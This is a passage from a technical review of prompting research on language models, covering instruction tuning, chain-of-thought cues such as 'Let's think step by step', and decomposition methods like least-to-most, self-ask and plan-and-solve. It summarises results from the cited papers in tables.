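The paper's text gives an average loss of over five points, but these figures average 3.8. The losses varied widely between tasks. The smaller Alpaca lost 15.7 points when sorting items into several categories, while T0++ gained 0.2 on the exam questions. New wordings also gave less consistent results. On one group of question-answering tasks, the standard deviation of the larger Flan-T5's scores rose from 1.8 to 8.5 points.

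Part of the gap may come from differences in content and style rather than novelty. The instructions from training were general, such as a request to pick one category from a list, whereas the students wrote many of theirs for a particular task. The exam questions fit the novelty explanation better, because the students' instructions for them produced internal activity close to that of the familiar instructions, and the losses were small.

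Sun and colleagues also gave the larger Flan-T5 an instruction from its training data that belonged to a completely different task but asked for the same format of answer. On average over seven datasets, the model scored higher with this wrong but familiar instruction than with a suitable new one. The gap between familiar and new wordings did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion weights. However, they improved results on new wordings with extra training that made the model represent equivalent instructions more alike.

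### Does instruction tuning teach skills?

A model that does better after instruction tuning may have become more skilled at its tasks, or it may only have become better at recognising which task a request calls for. These two possibilities correspond to the two factors in the task-inference equation.

In 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues argued mainly for recognition in *LIMA*. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format and style to use with people. They fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

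Later that year, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared tuned models with their base versions token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. At most positions, both versions ranked the same token first. They differed mostly in stylistic wording, such as linking phrases and safety disclaimers.

FLAN's results also fit the hypothesis fairly well. Its instruction tuning took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining, yet the model improved on types of task absent from the tuning data. But when Wei and colleagues gave the same training to models with 8 billion weights or fewer, performance on unfamiliar tasks fell. They suggest that learning the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. Sanh and colleagues found gains in a model with only 3 billion weights, though it had a different design and a different kind of pretraining.

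The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from tests with objectively right answers. Judges comparing chatbot replies may reward a confident, well-organised style, which a thousand examples can teach. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned several families of open models on growing numbers of examples. A handful was enough to teach the style, but scores on maths and multi-step questions kept rising with more examples. With suitable training, models also became much better at using knowledge that was new to them.

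The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a skill. Stiennon and colleagues got better summaries by training on human preferences. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that the base model already knew how to write both careful and careless summaries, and that training made it choose the careful kind. That reply is harder to make about a maths score that keeps improving with more training. The claim that tuning adds almost no skill looks too strong, but a small amount of tuning can be enough to make an existing skill available on request.

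### When the layout outweighs the instruction

A model may have a skill and still not use it as instructed. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models instructions that conflict with the usual task. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a maths problem. Each task had three usual instructions and three conflicting ones. This report paraphrases some of the longer instructions.

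| Task | Usual instructions | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | "Answer the multiple-choice question correctly."; "Select the option that best answers the question."; "Select the single option that correctly answers the question." | "Answer the multiple-choice question incorrectly."; "Intentionally select an incorrect option for the question."; find the correct option, do not select it, and select an incorrect one |
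| Sentiment | "Classify the sentiment of the following text correctly."; say whether the text is positive or negative; read the text and identify its correct sentiment | Classify the text, "then return the opposite sentiment"; find the correct sentiment first, then output the opposite label; identify the correct sentiment, do not output it, and output the incorrect label |
| Maths | "Answer the following question correctly."; "Solve the math word problem below."; "Find the correct answer to the following problem." | Call the correct answer x and return 2x instead; find the answer internally, multiply it by 2 and return the result; give a "transformed answer", which must be 2x if the correct answer is x |

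Multiple-choice questions about a passage used similar lines with an added instruction to read it. The rest of the prompt stayed the same: the question or text, a reminder of the answer format such as "Return only one letter", and the word "Answer:".

Farajidizaji and Raina took the items that a model got right under the usual instruction and counted how often it gave the same answer under the conflicting one, as a measure of how often it did the usual task anyway. The table shows this percentage for one dataset per task, averaged over the three wordings.

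| Model size (billions of weights) | Questions about a school reading passage | Sentiment of film reviews | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

In the arithmetic column, the percentages for the two smallest models are based on only about 16 and 11 problems for each wording, because those models solved fewer than one in ten of the 180 problems. A low percentage also doesn't prove that a model doubled the answer, because any number other than the original answer lowers it. The largest model solved 97% of the problems under the usual instructions but still gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-weight model did.

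Wording mattered most for the mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-weight model gave the true sentiment 57% of the time when told to give the opposite, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. A deviation that large among three percentages means the best and worst wordings were more than 80 points apart.

On the multiple-choice reading questions, the 2-billion-weight model chose the correct option 81.1% of the time when told to answer correctly and 80.6% of the time when told to answer incorrectly. Inability cannot explain the second result, because picking an option at random would give a wrong answer three times in four. The model must have been working out the right answers in both cases.

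The most likely explanation is that the layout itself acts as a cue. In training, a question with four lettered options and the word "Answer:" is nearly always followed by the correct letter. Suppose, using invented figures, that this layout alone makes a correct answer 1,000 times as likely as a deliberately wrong one. If the word "incorrectly" is 50 times as likely to appear in a prompt that calls for a wrong answer, a correct answer is still 20 times as likely as a wrong one, and the model gives it about 95% of the time. For a wrong answer to be 20 times as likely as a correct one, the word would have to be 20,000 times as likely to appear in such a prompt. If this explanation is right, larger models comply more often because they give the instruction more weight relative to the layout.

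Farajidizaji and Raina caution that their measurements show when models fail to comply, but not why. They also switched off the models' written reasoning. For multiple choice and sentiment, they compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers as the first token, so a model could not write down the right answer before avoiding it. That could have made the conflicting instructions harder to follow, although the largest model usually followed them.

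The layout explanation would also account for Flan-T5's success with wrong but familiar instructions. Those instructions named the wrong task but asked for the right answer format, and the model may have been able to identify the task from the test items alone.

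## "Let's think step by step" as a cue for written reasoning

"Let's think step by step" changes what a model writes before it answers, whereas "TL;DR:" calls for a particular kind of answer. In early 2022 researchers got models to write out their working by putting solved examples in the prompt. A few months later another team showed that this one sentence could produce much of the same effect.

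### Examples that show their working

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added reasoning to each solved example in an ordinary few-shot prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11. The new version first shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. In the test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Given the ordinary example, the model answered 27. Given the example with reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

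The team wrote eight examples like this and used them on almost all its maths tests. On GSM8K, a dataset of school maths word problems, the examples raised the score of Google's PaLM model with 540 billion weights from 17.9% to 56.9%. Only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more improved. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than they did with ordinary examples. Scores on single-step problems improved little or not at all, even in large models.

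### One phrase for the reasoning, another for the answer

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples. Their method runs the model twice, with a different phrase each time. One of their test problems is to work out how many days Megan's candy will last if she gets 11 pieces from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day.

| Prompt | What the model sees | What it writes |
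|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | The problem, then "The answer (arabic numerals) is" | 3 days |
| With the cue, first run | The problem, then "Let's think step by step." | Megan has 16 pieces, which makes 8 for day one and 8 for day two |
| With the cue, second run | Everything from the first run, then "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" | 2 |

The right answer is 2. Written reasoning can end in many ways, so the second phrase marks where the scoring software should look for the answer. The software takes the first number, capital letter, or "yes" or "no" after that phrase, depending on the type of question.

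The prompt without "Let's think step by step" instead uses "The answer is", which cues the model to give a number immediately, without showing any working first. The experiment therefore compares a cue for reasoning with a cue for an immediate answer, and a model left to reply freely might do better than the baseline suggests.

### Results on twelve datasets

Most of the results come from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Kojima and colleagues scored it once with an answer phrase that specified the format, such as "The answer (Yes or No) is", and once with just "The answer is", preceded by "Therefore," when the cue was used. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

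| Dataset | Format named, no cue | Format named, cue | Plain phrase, no cue | Plain phrase, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (sums with several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 22.4 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 31.9 |
| SVAMP (varied word problems) | 58.8 | 62.1 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| SingleEq (easy sums) | 74.6 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
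| AddSub (easy sums) | 72.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no general knowledge) | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 | 67.5 | 33.6 | 61.8 |
| Shuffled Objects (who holds what after swaps) | 31.3 | 52.4 | 29.7 | 52.9 |
| Last Letters (join the last letters of four names) | 0.2 | 57.6 | – | – |
| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up?) | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |

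The cue helped most on problems that need several steps in order. It made little difference on easy arithmetic, and it lowered scores on CommonsenseQA.

The StrategyQA row shows how much can depend on the answer phrase. When that phrase included "(Yes or No)", the cue seemed to add 42 points. Removing those words from the baseline's answer phrase raised its score from 12.7% to 54.3% without any reasoning, and the cue then lowered accuracy by 2 points. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would score far above 12.7%, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain that result. Many replies probably contained no "yes" or "no" for the software to find, though the paper does not explain the low score. On Coin Flip, the same change cut the cue's gain from 79 points to 34. Part of the original gain on both tasks came from how the software extracted answers, not from reasoning.

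The main maths results depend much less on the answer phrase. The gain on MultiArith is 61 points with one phrase and 57 with the other, and on GSM8K it is 30 and 28.

Solved examples with reasoning still did better than the cue. With eight of them, text-davinci-002 scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, compared with 33.8% and 15.6% with eight examples that gave only answers. But the examples had to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues used reasoned examples from CommonsenseQA on MultiArith, the score was 27.0%, compared with 78.7% from the cue alone. Models may be copying the form of the reasoning they are shown. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) counted keywords in models' reasoning and found that the models tended to repeat words for time and action from the worked examples, while taking numbers from the question.

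Kojima and colleagues also read samples of the reasoning that the cue produced on MultiArith. Of 50 correct answers, 47 had sound reasoning. Some answers were wrong because the model kept reasoning after it had reached the correct one. In one problem, 15 people eat at a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and the 8 children eat free. The model correctly found that 7 adults would pay $35, then added the 8 children to get $43.

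On CommonsenseQA, the model's reasoning was often sensible but did not reach the expected answer. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that toy cars are in children's rooms and children's rooms are in houses, and chose "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which it had chosen without the cue. The model also sometimes ended by naming several options when the question allowed only one.

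### Sixteen phrases compared

Kojima and colleagues tested how much the wording mattered by using 16 phrases in the first run for the 600 MultiArith problems. They also printed the model's response to the problem about Megan's candy for each phrase.

| Phrase | Type | Accuracy (%) | Answer for Megan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | Encourages reasoning | 78.7 | 2 |
| "First," | Encourages reasoning | 77.3 | 2 |
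| "Let's think about this logically." | Encourages reasoning | 74.5 | 2 |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | Encourages reasoning | 72.2 | 2 |
| "Let's be realistic and think step by step." | Encourages reasoning | 70.8 | 2 |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | Encourages reasoning | 70.3 | 2 |
| "Let's think" | Encourages reasoning | 57.5 | 16 |
| "Before we dive into the answer," | Encourages reasoning | 55.7 | 2 |
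| "The answer is after the proof." | Encourages reasoning | 45.7 | 2 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | Misleading | 18.8 | 8 |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | Misleading | 18.7 | 4 |
| "Let's count the number of "a" in the question." | Misleading | 16.7 | 11 |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | Misleading | 9.3 | 8 |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | Irrelevant | 17.5 | 2 |
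| "Abrakadabra!" | Irrelevant | 15.5 | 2 |
| "It's a beautiful day." | Irrelevant | 13.1 | 8 |
| No phrase | – | 17.7 | 3 |

The irrelevant phrases serve as a control. With them, the model had the same two runs and the same room to write, yet none of the phrases beat the baseline, so neither extra prompt text nor a second run was enough to beat it. Two of these phrases still produced the right answer to the question about Megan, but only by luck. After "Abrakadabra!" the model wrote that the candy would last 2.75 days, and in the second run it shortened this to 2.

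Scores for the phrases that encourage reasoning vary by 33 points. "First," comes within about eight problems of the best phrase without mentioning thinking, probably because hardly anything can follow it except a first step. "Let's think" scores 21 points less than the full sentence. On Megan's problem, the model continued "Let's think" with "about this in terms of days" and concluded that she would get candy for 16 days. A phrase seems to work better the more strongly it suggests that a series of steps comes next. Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrases automatically, and others later found ways to do so.

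### Model size and training

In Kojima and colleagues' 2022 tests, the cue barely improved small models' scores on MultiArith. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Instruction-tuned? | Without the cue (%) | With the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | No | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3, second largest | 6.7 | No | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| T0++ | 11 | Yes | 2.8 | 3.2 |
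| OPT (from Meta) | 13 | No | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 | No | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| text-curie-001 | Not published | Yes | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | Not published | Yes | 8.0 | 47.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Not published | Yes | 17.7 | 78.7 |

Some small models responded to the phrase with the format of a step-by-step solution but lacked the skill to fill in the steps. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, answered a problem about cupcakes by writing "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and so on past Step 25, with nothing between the labels.

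The largest GPT-3 was a base model, so its rise from 3.3% to 19.0% must have come from pretraining. Web pages contain many worked solutions, and phrases like "Let's think step by step" plausibly introduce some of them. PaLM, also tested as a base model, went from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The gains were larger in OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, where tuning may have strengthened the cue, improved the arithmetic, or both. Kojima and colleagues note that they had little information about these models' training data.

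### Why writing out steps helps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. To answer Megan's problem immediately, it has to add 11 and 5 and divide the sum by 8 before it writes the first digit. If it writes out the steps, the 16 becomes part of the text, and the model can use it when producing every later token, so it only has to divide 16 by 8.

In symbols, the cue acts by way of the reasoning text:

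P(answer | question, cue) = sum over reasoning texts of P(reasoning | question, cue) × P(answer | question, cue, reasoning)

The sum covers every text the model might write before its answer, including no text at all. A good cue shifts probability towards texts that make the right answer likely. But the question is still in the context when the model answers. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) points out that the model can therefore answer from the question directly, whatever the written reasoning contains. Tests are needed to determine whether the steps affect the answer.

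Wei and colleagues tested three other explanations for their gains, using PaLM and LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights:

- **More computation.** The examples showed a row of dots before the answer, as many as there were characters in the equation for the problem. This gave the model extra tokens without content. Scores were about the same as with ordinary examples.
- **Recalling relevant knowledge.** The examples put the reasoning after the answer, so it could remind the model of useful facts but the answer could not build on it. Again, scores hardly changed.
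- **Getting an equation.** The examples gave only an equation before the answer. This did little for GSM8K, but helped on datasets with one or two steps, where the equation is easy to see from the question.

In these models, then, the content of the steps mattered, and so did their position before the answer.

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) looks to the training data to explain why a model would get each step right but miss the conclusion. Its example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages link France directly to the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two connections that appear often in its training data.

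Suppose A affects C only through B. The chance of C given A is then

P(C | A) = sum over values of B of P(C | B) × P(B | A)

In a made-up example, B is true in 90% of cases where A is true, and C is true in 90% of cases where B is true and 10% where B is false. The chance of C given A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model whose training data never includes A and C together may fall back on how common C is overall, say 0.5. It can get close to 0.82 by first working out whether B is true.

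Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple chain of variables. They then trained small networks on artificial worlds, each with 100 linked yes-or-no variables. Each training sample gave the values of a few neighbouring variables, such as "X42=1", but never showed certain strongly related pairs together. To test each network, they asked it to infer one member of such a pair from the other, either immediately or after filling in other variables of its own choosing.

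Filling in other variables first gave more accurate probabilities, and the network usually picked useful variables to fill in. Irrelevant variables did not help. There was also little benefit when each training sample showed nearly all the variables, or when the neighbourhoods grouped variables that had little influence on one another and so gave the network no reliable steps to chain together. Learning from local samples was also efficient, since a network trained on all the variables, including the pairs in question, needed over three times as much training to predict as well without filling in other variables first.

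These networks were never given English text or any cue, so the experiment explains why intermediate steps help but not why a particular phrase prompts a model to produce them. The explanation fits Megan's problem reasonably well, because calculations like 11 + 5 and 16 ÷ 8 are common in text, but text rarely links 11, 5 and 8 directly to 2.

### Reasoning without a cue

If the phrase only makes an existing skill more likely to appear, there should be other ways to elicit that skill. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, found one that does not change the prompt. They gave base models a question followed by "A:" and looked at the ten most probable first tokens instead of only the top one. They then let the model continue from each one, always taking the most probable next token.

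One problem was to find the total price of 16 glasses that cost $5 each, except that every second glass cost 60% of that. When PaLM 2, PaLM's successor, started with its most probable first token, it immediately answered "$60.00", which is wrong. Starting with its tenth choice, "We", it wrote out a calculation and reached the right answer, $64. The model was also asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. It answered "odd" when it started with its first choice of token, but with its fourth choice it gave the year first, 1964, and then answered "even".

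To choose among the ten continuations, Wang and Zhou used the model's confidence in its answer. They calculated the gap in probability between the top two candidates for each token of the answer, then averaged these gaps. The $64 answer scored 0.994, and the immediate answer of $60 scored 0.029. Among the first 100 GSM8K problems, the highest-scoring continuation contained written reasoning 88% of the time.

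| Method on GSM8K, with no cue | Mistral-7B (%) | PaLM 2, large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable first token | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Majority answer from ten random samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Most confident of ten different first tokens | 25.1 | 63.2 |

The middle row shows that ten attempts alone are not enough. Random samples nearly always began with a direct answer, because the model assigned most of the probability to those openings. An instruction-tuned version of the large PaLM 2 scored 67.8%, only slightly more than the base model did with this method.

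This is good evidence that the base models already had the skill and that a cue such as "Let's think step by step" raises the probability of openings that lead to it. Mistral-7B also shows that the threshold of about 100 billion weights applied to the models of 2022, not to language models in general. But on complex artificial tasks, Wang and Zhou found few continuations with useful reasoning, and they think solved examples in the prompt do teach the model something on those tasks.

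### Which tasks benefit

By 2024 many researchers were asking models for step-by-step reasoning on every kind of task. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether this was worthwhile in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared reasoning with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons between them. Reasoning raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking a coin through several flips), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

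The team then ran its own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets, avoiding some weaknesses of the 2022 comparison. The direct-answer prompts explicitly asked for an immediate answer, and the researchers adapted the scoring software to each model and dataset so that few answers went unread. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder problems. There was little or no difference on questions about common sense, language and reading.

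Sprague and colleagues split the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. An equals sign is a rough test for mathematics, but the result suggests that the gain came mostly from mathematical questions.

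StrategyQA, a benchmark designed so that each question requires several facts, was one of a few exceptions. Ten of the 14 models improved on it significantly. In the 2022 results, the gain on StrategyQA had depended on the answer phrase.

Sprague and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps more with planning a solution or with carrying it out. They had models turn a maths problem into a short Python program, then either answer immediately, work through the program in writing, or pass it to a computer to run. On many datasets, answering immediately after planning gave less than half of the benefit of written reasoning. Working through the program in writing did much better, and running it usually did best. Written reasoning seems to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, which a calculator or a program does more reliably.

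### Where written reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where reasoning hurts performance. Psychologists know of several tasks that people do worse at when they put their thoughts into words. The team predicted that models would also do worse at these tasks if the cause was shared with people, such as the limits of language, rather than specific to people, such as a short memory.

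One task was to learn an artificial grammar, meaning hidden rules for which letters can follow which. The model saw 15 strings that obeyed the rules and had to judge whether a new one did. Half the new strings broke the rules by a single letter. There were 4,400 problems from 100 grammars, and guessing would score 50%. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% for GPT-4o, from 70.7% to 62.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 65.9% to 57.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. Of the eight models tested both ways, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse, scoring 65.9% without reasoning and 67.7% with it. People, too, can often recognise strings like these without being able to state the rules, and may do worse when they try.

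In the second task, a model saw a face and had to pick out the same person from five pictures. All the faces in a problem matched on seven features, including age group, eye colour and hair type, so the obvious written description would fit every face. All six models tested did worse with reasoning. The third task was to learn labels that mostly followed a rule but had exceptions. Models went through a list of ten items up to 15 times and received feedback. Reasoning increased the number of passes they needed by up to 331%. Liu and colleagues suggest that explaining a label in words favours general rules, which fail on the exceptions.

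Liu and colleagues expected reasoning to do no harm on three other tasks, because people's difficulties came from limits that models lack or because the models already did poorly at the task. In one task, the choice was between four apartments with 320 features each. People had seen the features for only four seconds, while models could look back at the whole list, and reasoning improved the models' choices. In the 2024 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues reported no negative effects on these three tasks, but in the version published in 2025 they describe the effects as mixed, with some negative ones.

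Human psychology is therefore an imperfect but useful guide to when written reasoning harms performance. Liu and colleagues compared 50 of their results with 378 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues. The results from Liu and colleagues included significantly more cases of harm, and the harm was larger.

Weaker statistical learning can also be an advantage. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that tests of implicit bias pick up statistical associations between words, much as the grammar task picks up patterns of letters. Reasoning lowered bias on these tests, but only in some cases.

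Longer reasoning still has mixed effects on everyday questions, even in newer models with built-in reasoning. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense puzzles, it helped with questions about what a speaker means when the literal reading is misleading. It hurt on some physics puzzles and trick wordings, where the model sometimes began with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

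## Instructions to split a problem into parts

"Let's think step by step" leaves a model free to write its working in any form. Decomposition is more specific because the model names smaller problems, solves each one and combines the results. In 2021, a year before the "step by step" paper, Reynolds and McDonell suggested prompting decomposition with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They showed GPT-3's responses to the phrase on two questions but did not measure its accuracy. Kojima and colleagues later tested it on MultiArith and found an accuracy of 72.2%.

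The phrase got GPT-3 to split both questions into parts, but not to solve either. One question was what f(f(3)) is if f(x) = x × x. GPT-3 correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, but then gave f(f(3)) as 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 instead of 9 × 9 = 81. The other was a word-analogy question from a school test. GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step procedure for questions of that type, but the printed response ends before GPT-3 applies it.

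### Four methods

Plan-and-solve prompting also uses an instruction with no worked examples. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced "Let's think step by step" with a longer cue: "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem ..." The model writes the plan and the solution in one response, and a second run extracts the answer, as in Kojima and colleagues' method. In a sample of 100 responses, 90 contained a plan, which is direct evidence that a phrase alone can trigger planning.

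The other three methods rely on worked examples of how to split a problem, so their results can't show that a phrase triggers the skill.

Least-to-most prompting, introduced in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), usually has two stages. First, the prompt contains examples of problems broken into easier ones, and the model breaks up the new problem in the same way. Then the model solves the smaller problems in order, ending with the original question, and each prompt includes the answers so far. For school maths, Zhou and colleagues merged the stages into one prompt with one example, in which Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. The words "Let's break down this problem:" introduce two questions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together, and the answers follow.

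*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-ask, a prompt format that splits a question into smaller ones. In its worked examples, the line "Are follow up questions needed here:" comes after the main question. "Follow up:" then introduces each smaller question, "Intermediate answer:" introduces its answer, and "So the final answer is:" introduces the answer to the main question. The model generates each smaller question after the previous answer, so the question can build on that answer. The labels also let software pass the smaller questions to a search engine.

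*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave each type of smaller problem its own prompt and examples. A main prompt shows the model how to write a series of questions and label each with the prompt that should handle it. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", the model first asks "What are the words in 'Jack Ryan'?" and labels this "split". It then uses the label "str_pos" for a question asking for each word's first letter, and "merge" for the last question, which joins the letters. A search engine or other program can replace any of these prompts.

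### What the original tests found

The table gives one main test of each method against a baseline of step-by-step reasoning. The plan-and-solve baseline uses the phrase "Let's think step by step" to prompt this reasoning, and the other baselines use worked examples.

| Method | Worked examples? | Model | Test | Baseline (%) | Method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-solve | No | text-davinci-003 | GSM8K | 56.4 | 58.2 |
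| Least-to-most | Yes | code-davinci-002 | SCAN, long commands | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| Self-ask | Yes | text-davinci-002 | Bamboogle, 125 two-step factual questions | 46.4 | 57.6 |
| Decomposed prompting | Yes | text-davinci-002 | Joining the third letters of names | Falls as lists get longer | Close to 100 |

Plan-and-solve is the only method in which a phrase is tested by itself, and it has the smallest gain, about 24 more of GSM8K's 1,319 problems solved. Over six maths datasets, it raised the average score from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer version called PS+, which also tells the model to extract the relevant numbers and calculate intermediate results, reached 76.7%, close to the 77.6% from hand-written worked examples. But on at least two of the datasets, the PS+ score is the best of several wordings that Wang and colleagues tried, so it is slightly inflated.

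Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K problems. The model missed a step in 12 problems with "Let's think step by step", 10 with plan-and-solve and 7 with PS+. It misunderstood the question in 26 or 27 problems with each prompt. A plan can stop a model from skipping a step, but it doesn't help much if the model has misread the question. Extra instructions don't always help. A prompt to extract the numbers first and then solve step by step, with no mention of a plan, scored only 50.5% on GSM8K.

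In SCAN, a model translates a command into a list of actions, so "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. Both prompts in the table had the same 14 examples of translating commands, but the least-to-most prompt also had eight examples of splitting long commands. On GSM8K, where the right split is harder to find, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4%, against 60.9% for step-by-step examples. It did better on problems that needed at least five steps (45.2% against 39.1%) but worse on those that needed two (74.5% against 76.7%).

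Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed once they split the problem into parts themselves. The model's main difficulty was finding the right smaller problems, not solving them. Examples of splitting one kind of problem also didn't help much with other kinds. For instance, maths examples were little use for a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

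Khot and colleagues checked whether their gain came only from spelling out more steps. They put the same detailed procedure into a single prompt, and it still did worse than separate prompts. The paper also reports a seemingly larger gain in maths, from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K. That gain came from a second prompt that extracted the final answer from the model's reasoning more reliably than a fixed text pattern did, not from decomposing the problems.

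### Knowing the parts but missing the whole

Press and colleagues designed self-ask to reduce the compositionality gap, their term for how often a model gets a two-part question wrong when it can answer both parts separately. The gap stayed at about 40% as GPT-3 models grew.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed that newer models can still fail a two-step question even when they can answer each step separately. One such question goes from a book to its author to the author's year of birth. Larger models do not necessarily do better. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested three sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 774 million weights. All three answered 93% or 94% of single-step questions correctly, but only 1% of two-step questions.

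Models often answer a two-step question with the intermediate answer instead of the final one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step questions. The models knew nearly every separate fact, but with one wording of the questions they answered only 11 or 12 correctly. A typical wrong answer for the capital of Hamlet's country was "Denmark".

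*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) suggests that the second step is the bottleneck. Larger models show stronger internal signs of having found the linking fact, but they are little better at using it. If the model writes "Denmark" first, the second step becomes an ordinary question about Denmark's capital. This would explain why self-ask helps, and it fits Prystawski and colleagues' account of why intermediate steps help in general.

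### One question under three prompts

A prompt in *AgentCoMa* (2025) includes the question "What is the capital of the second largest country in Africa by area?" The country is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and its capital is Kinshasa. The responses below are invented.

| Prompt | Successful response | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: the question, then "The answer is" | Kinshasa | **No second step:** the model answers "the Democratic Republic of the Congo" |
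| Plan-and-solve | Plan: find the second largest country by area, then its capital. The country is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so the answer is Kinshasa | **Wrong split:** the plan looks for the country with the second largest population, which is Ethiopia, and the answer is Addis Ababa |
| Self-ask | Follow up: which country is second largest by area? Intermediate answer: the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Follow up: what is its capital? Intermediate answer: Kinshasa. So the final answer is: Kinshasa | **Wrong sub-answer:** the model names Algeria, and the answer is Algiers |

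Algeria is a plausible mistake because it was Africa's second largest country until 2011, when South Sudan separated from Sudan, then the largest. Older web pages would support the wrong answer. With either decomposition prompt, the model could split the question wrongly, answer a part wrongly, or combine the answers wrongly by finding both the country and the capital but giving the country as its final answer.

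The model also combined parts incorrectly in Zhou and colleagues' tests. When joining the last letters of words, it sometimes added "w" to "dte" and got "dte". Least-to-most prompting failed on only 13 of the long SCAN commands. In seven of those failures, the model treated "after" as "and", which put the actions in the wrong order.

If a right answer requires every stage to go right, the chance of one is

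P(right answer) = P(right split) × P(right sub-answers | right split) × P(right combination | both)

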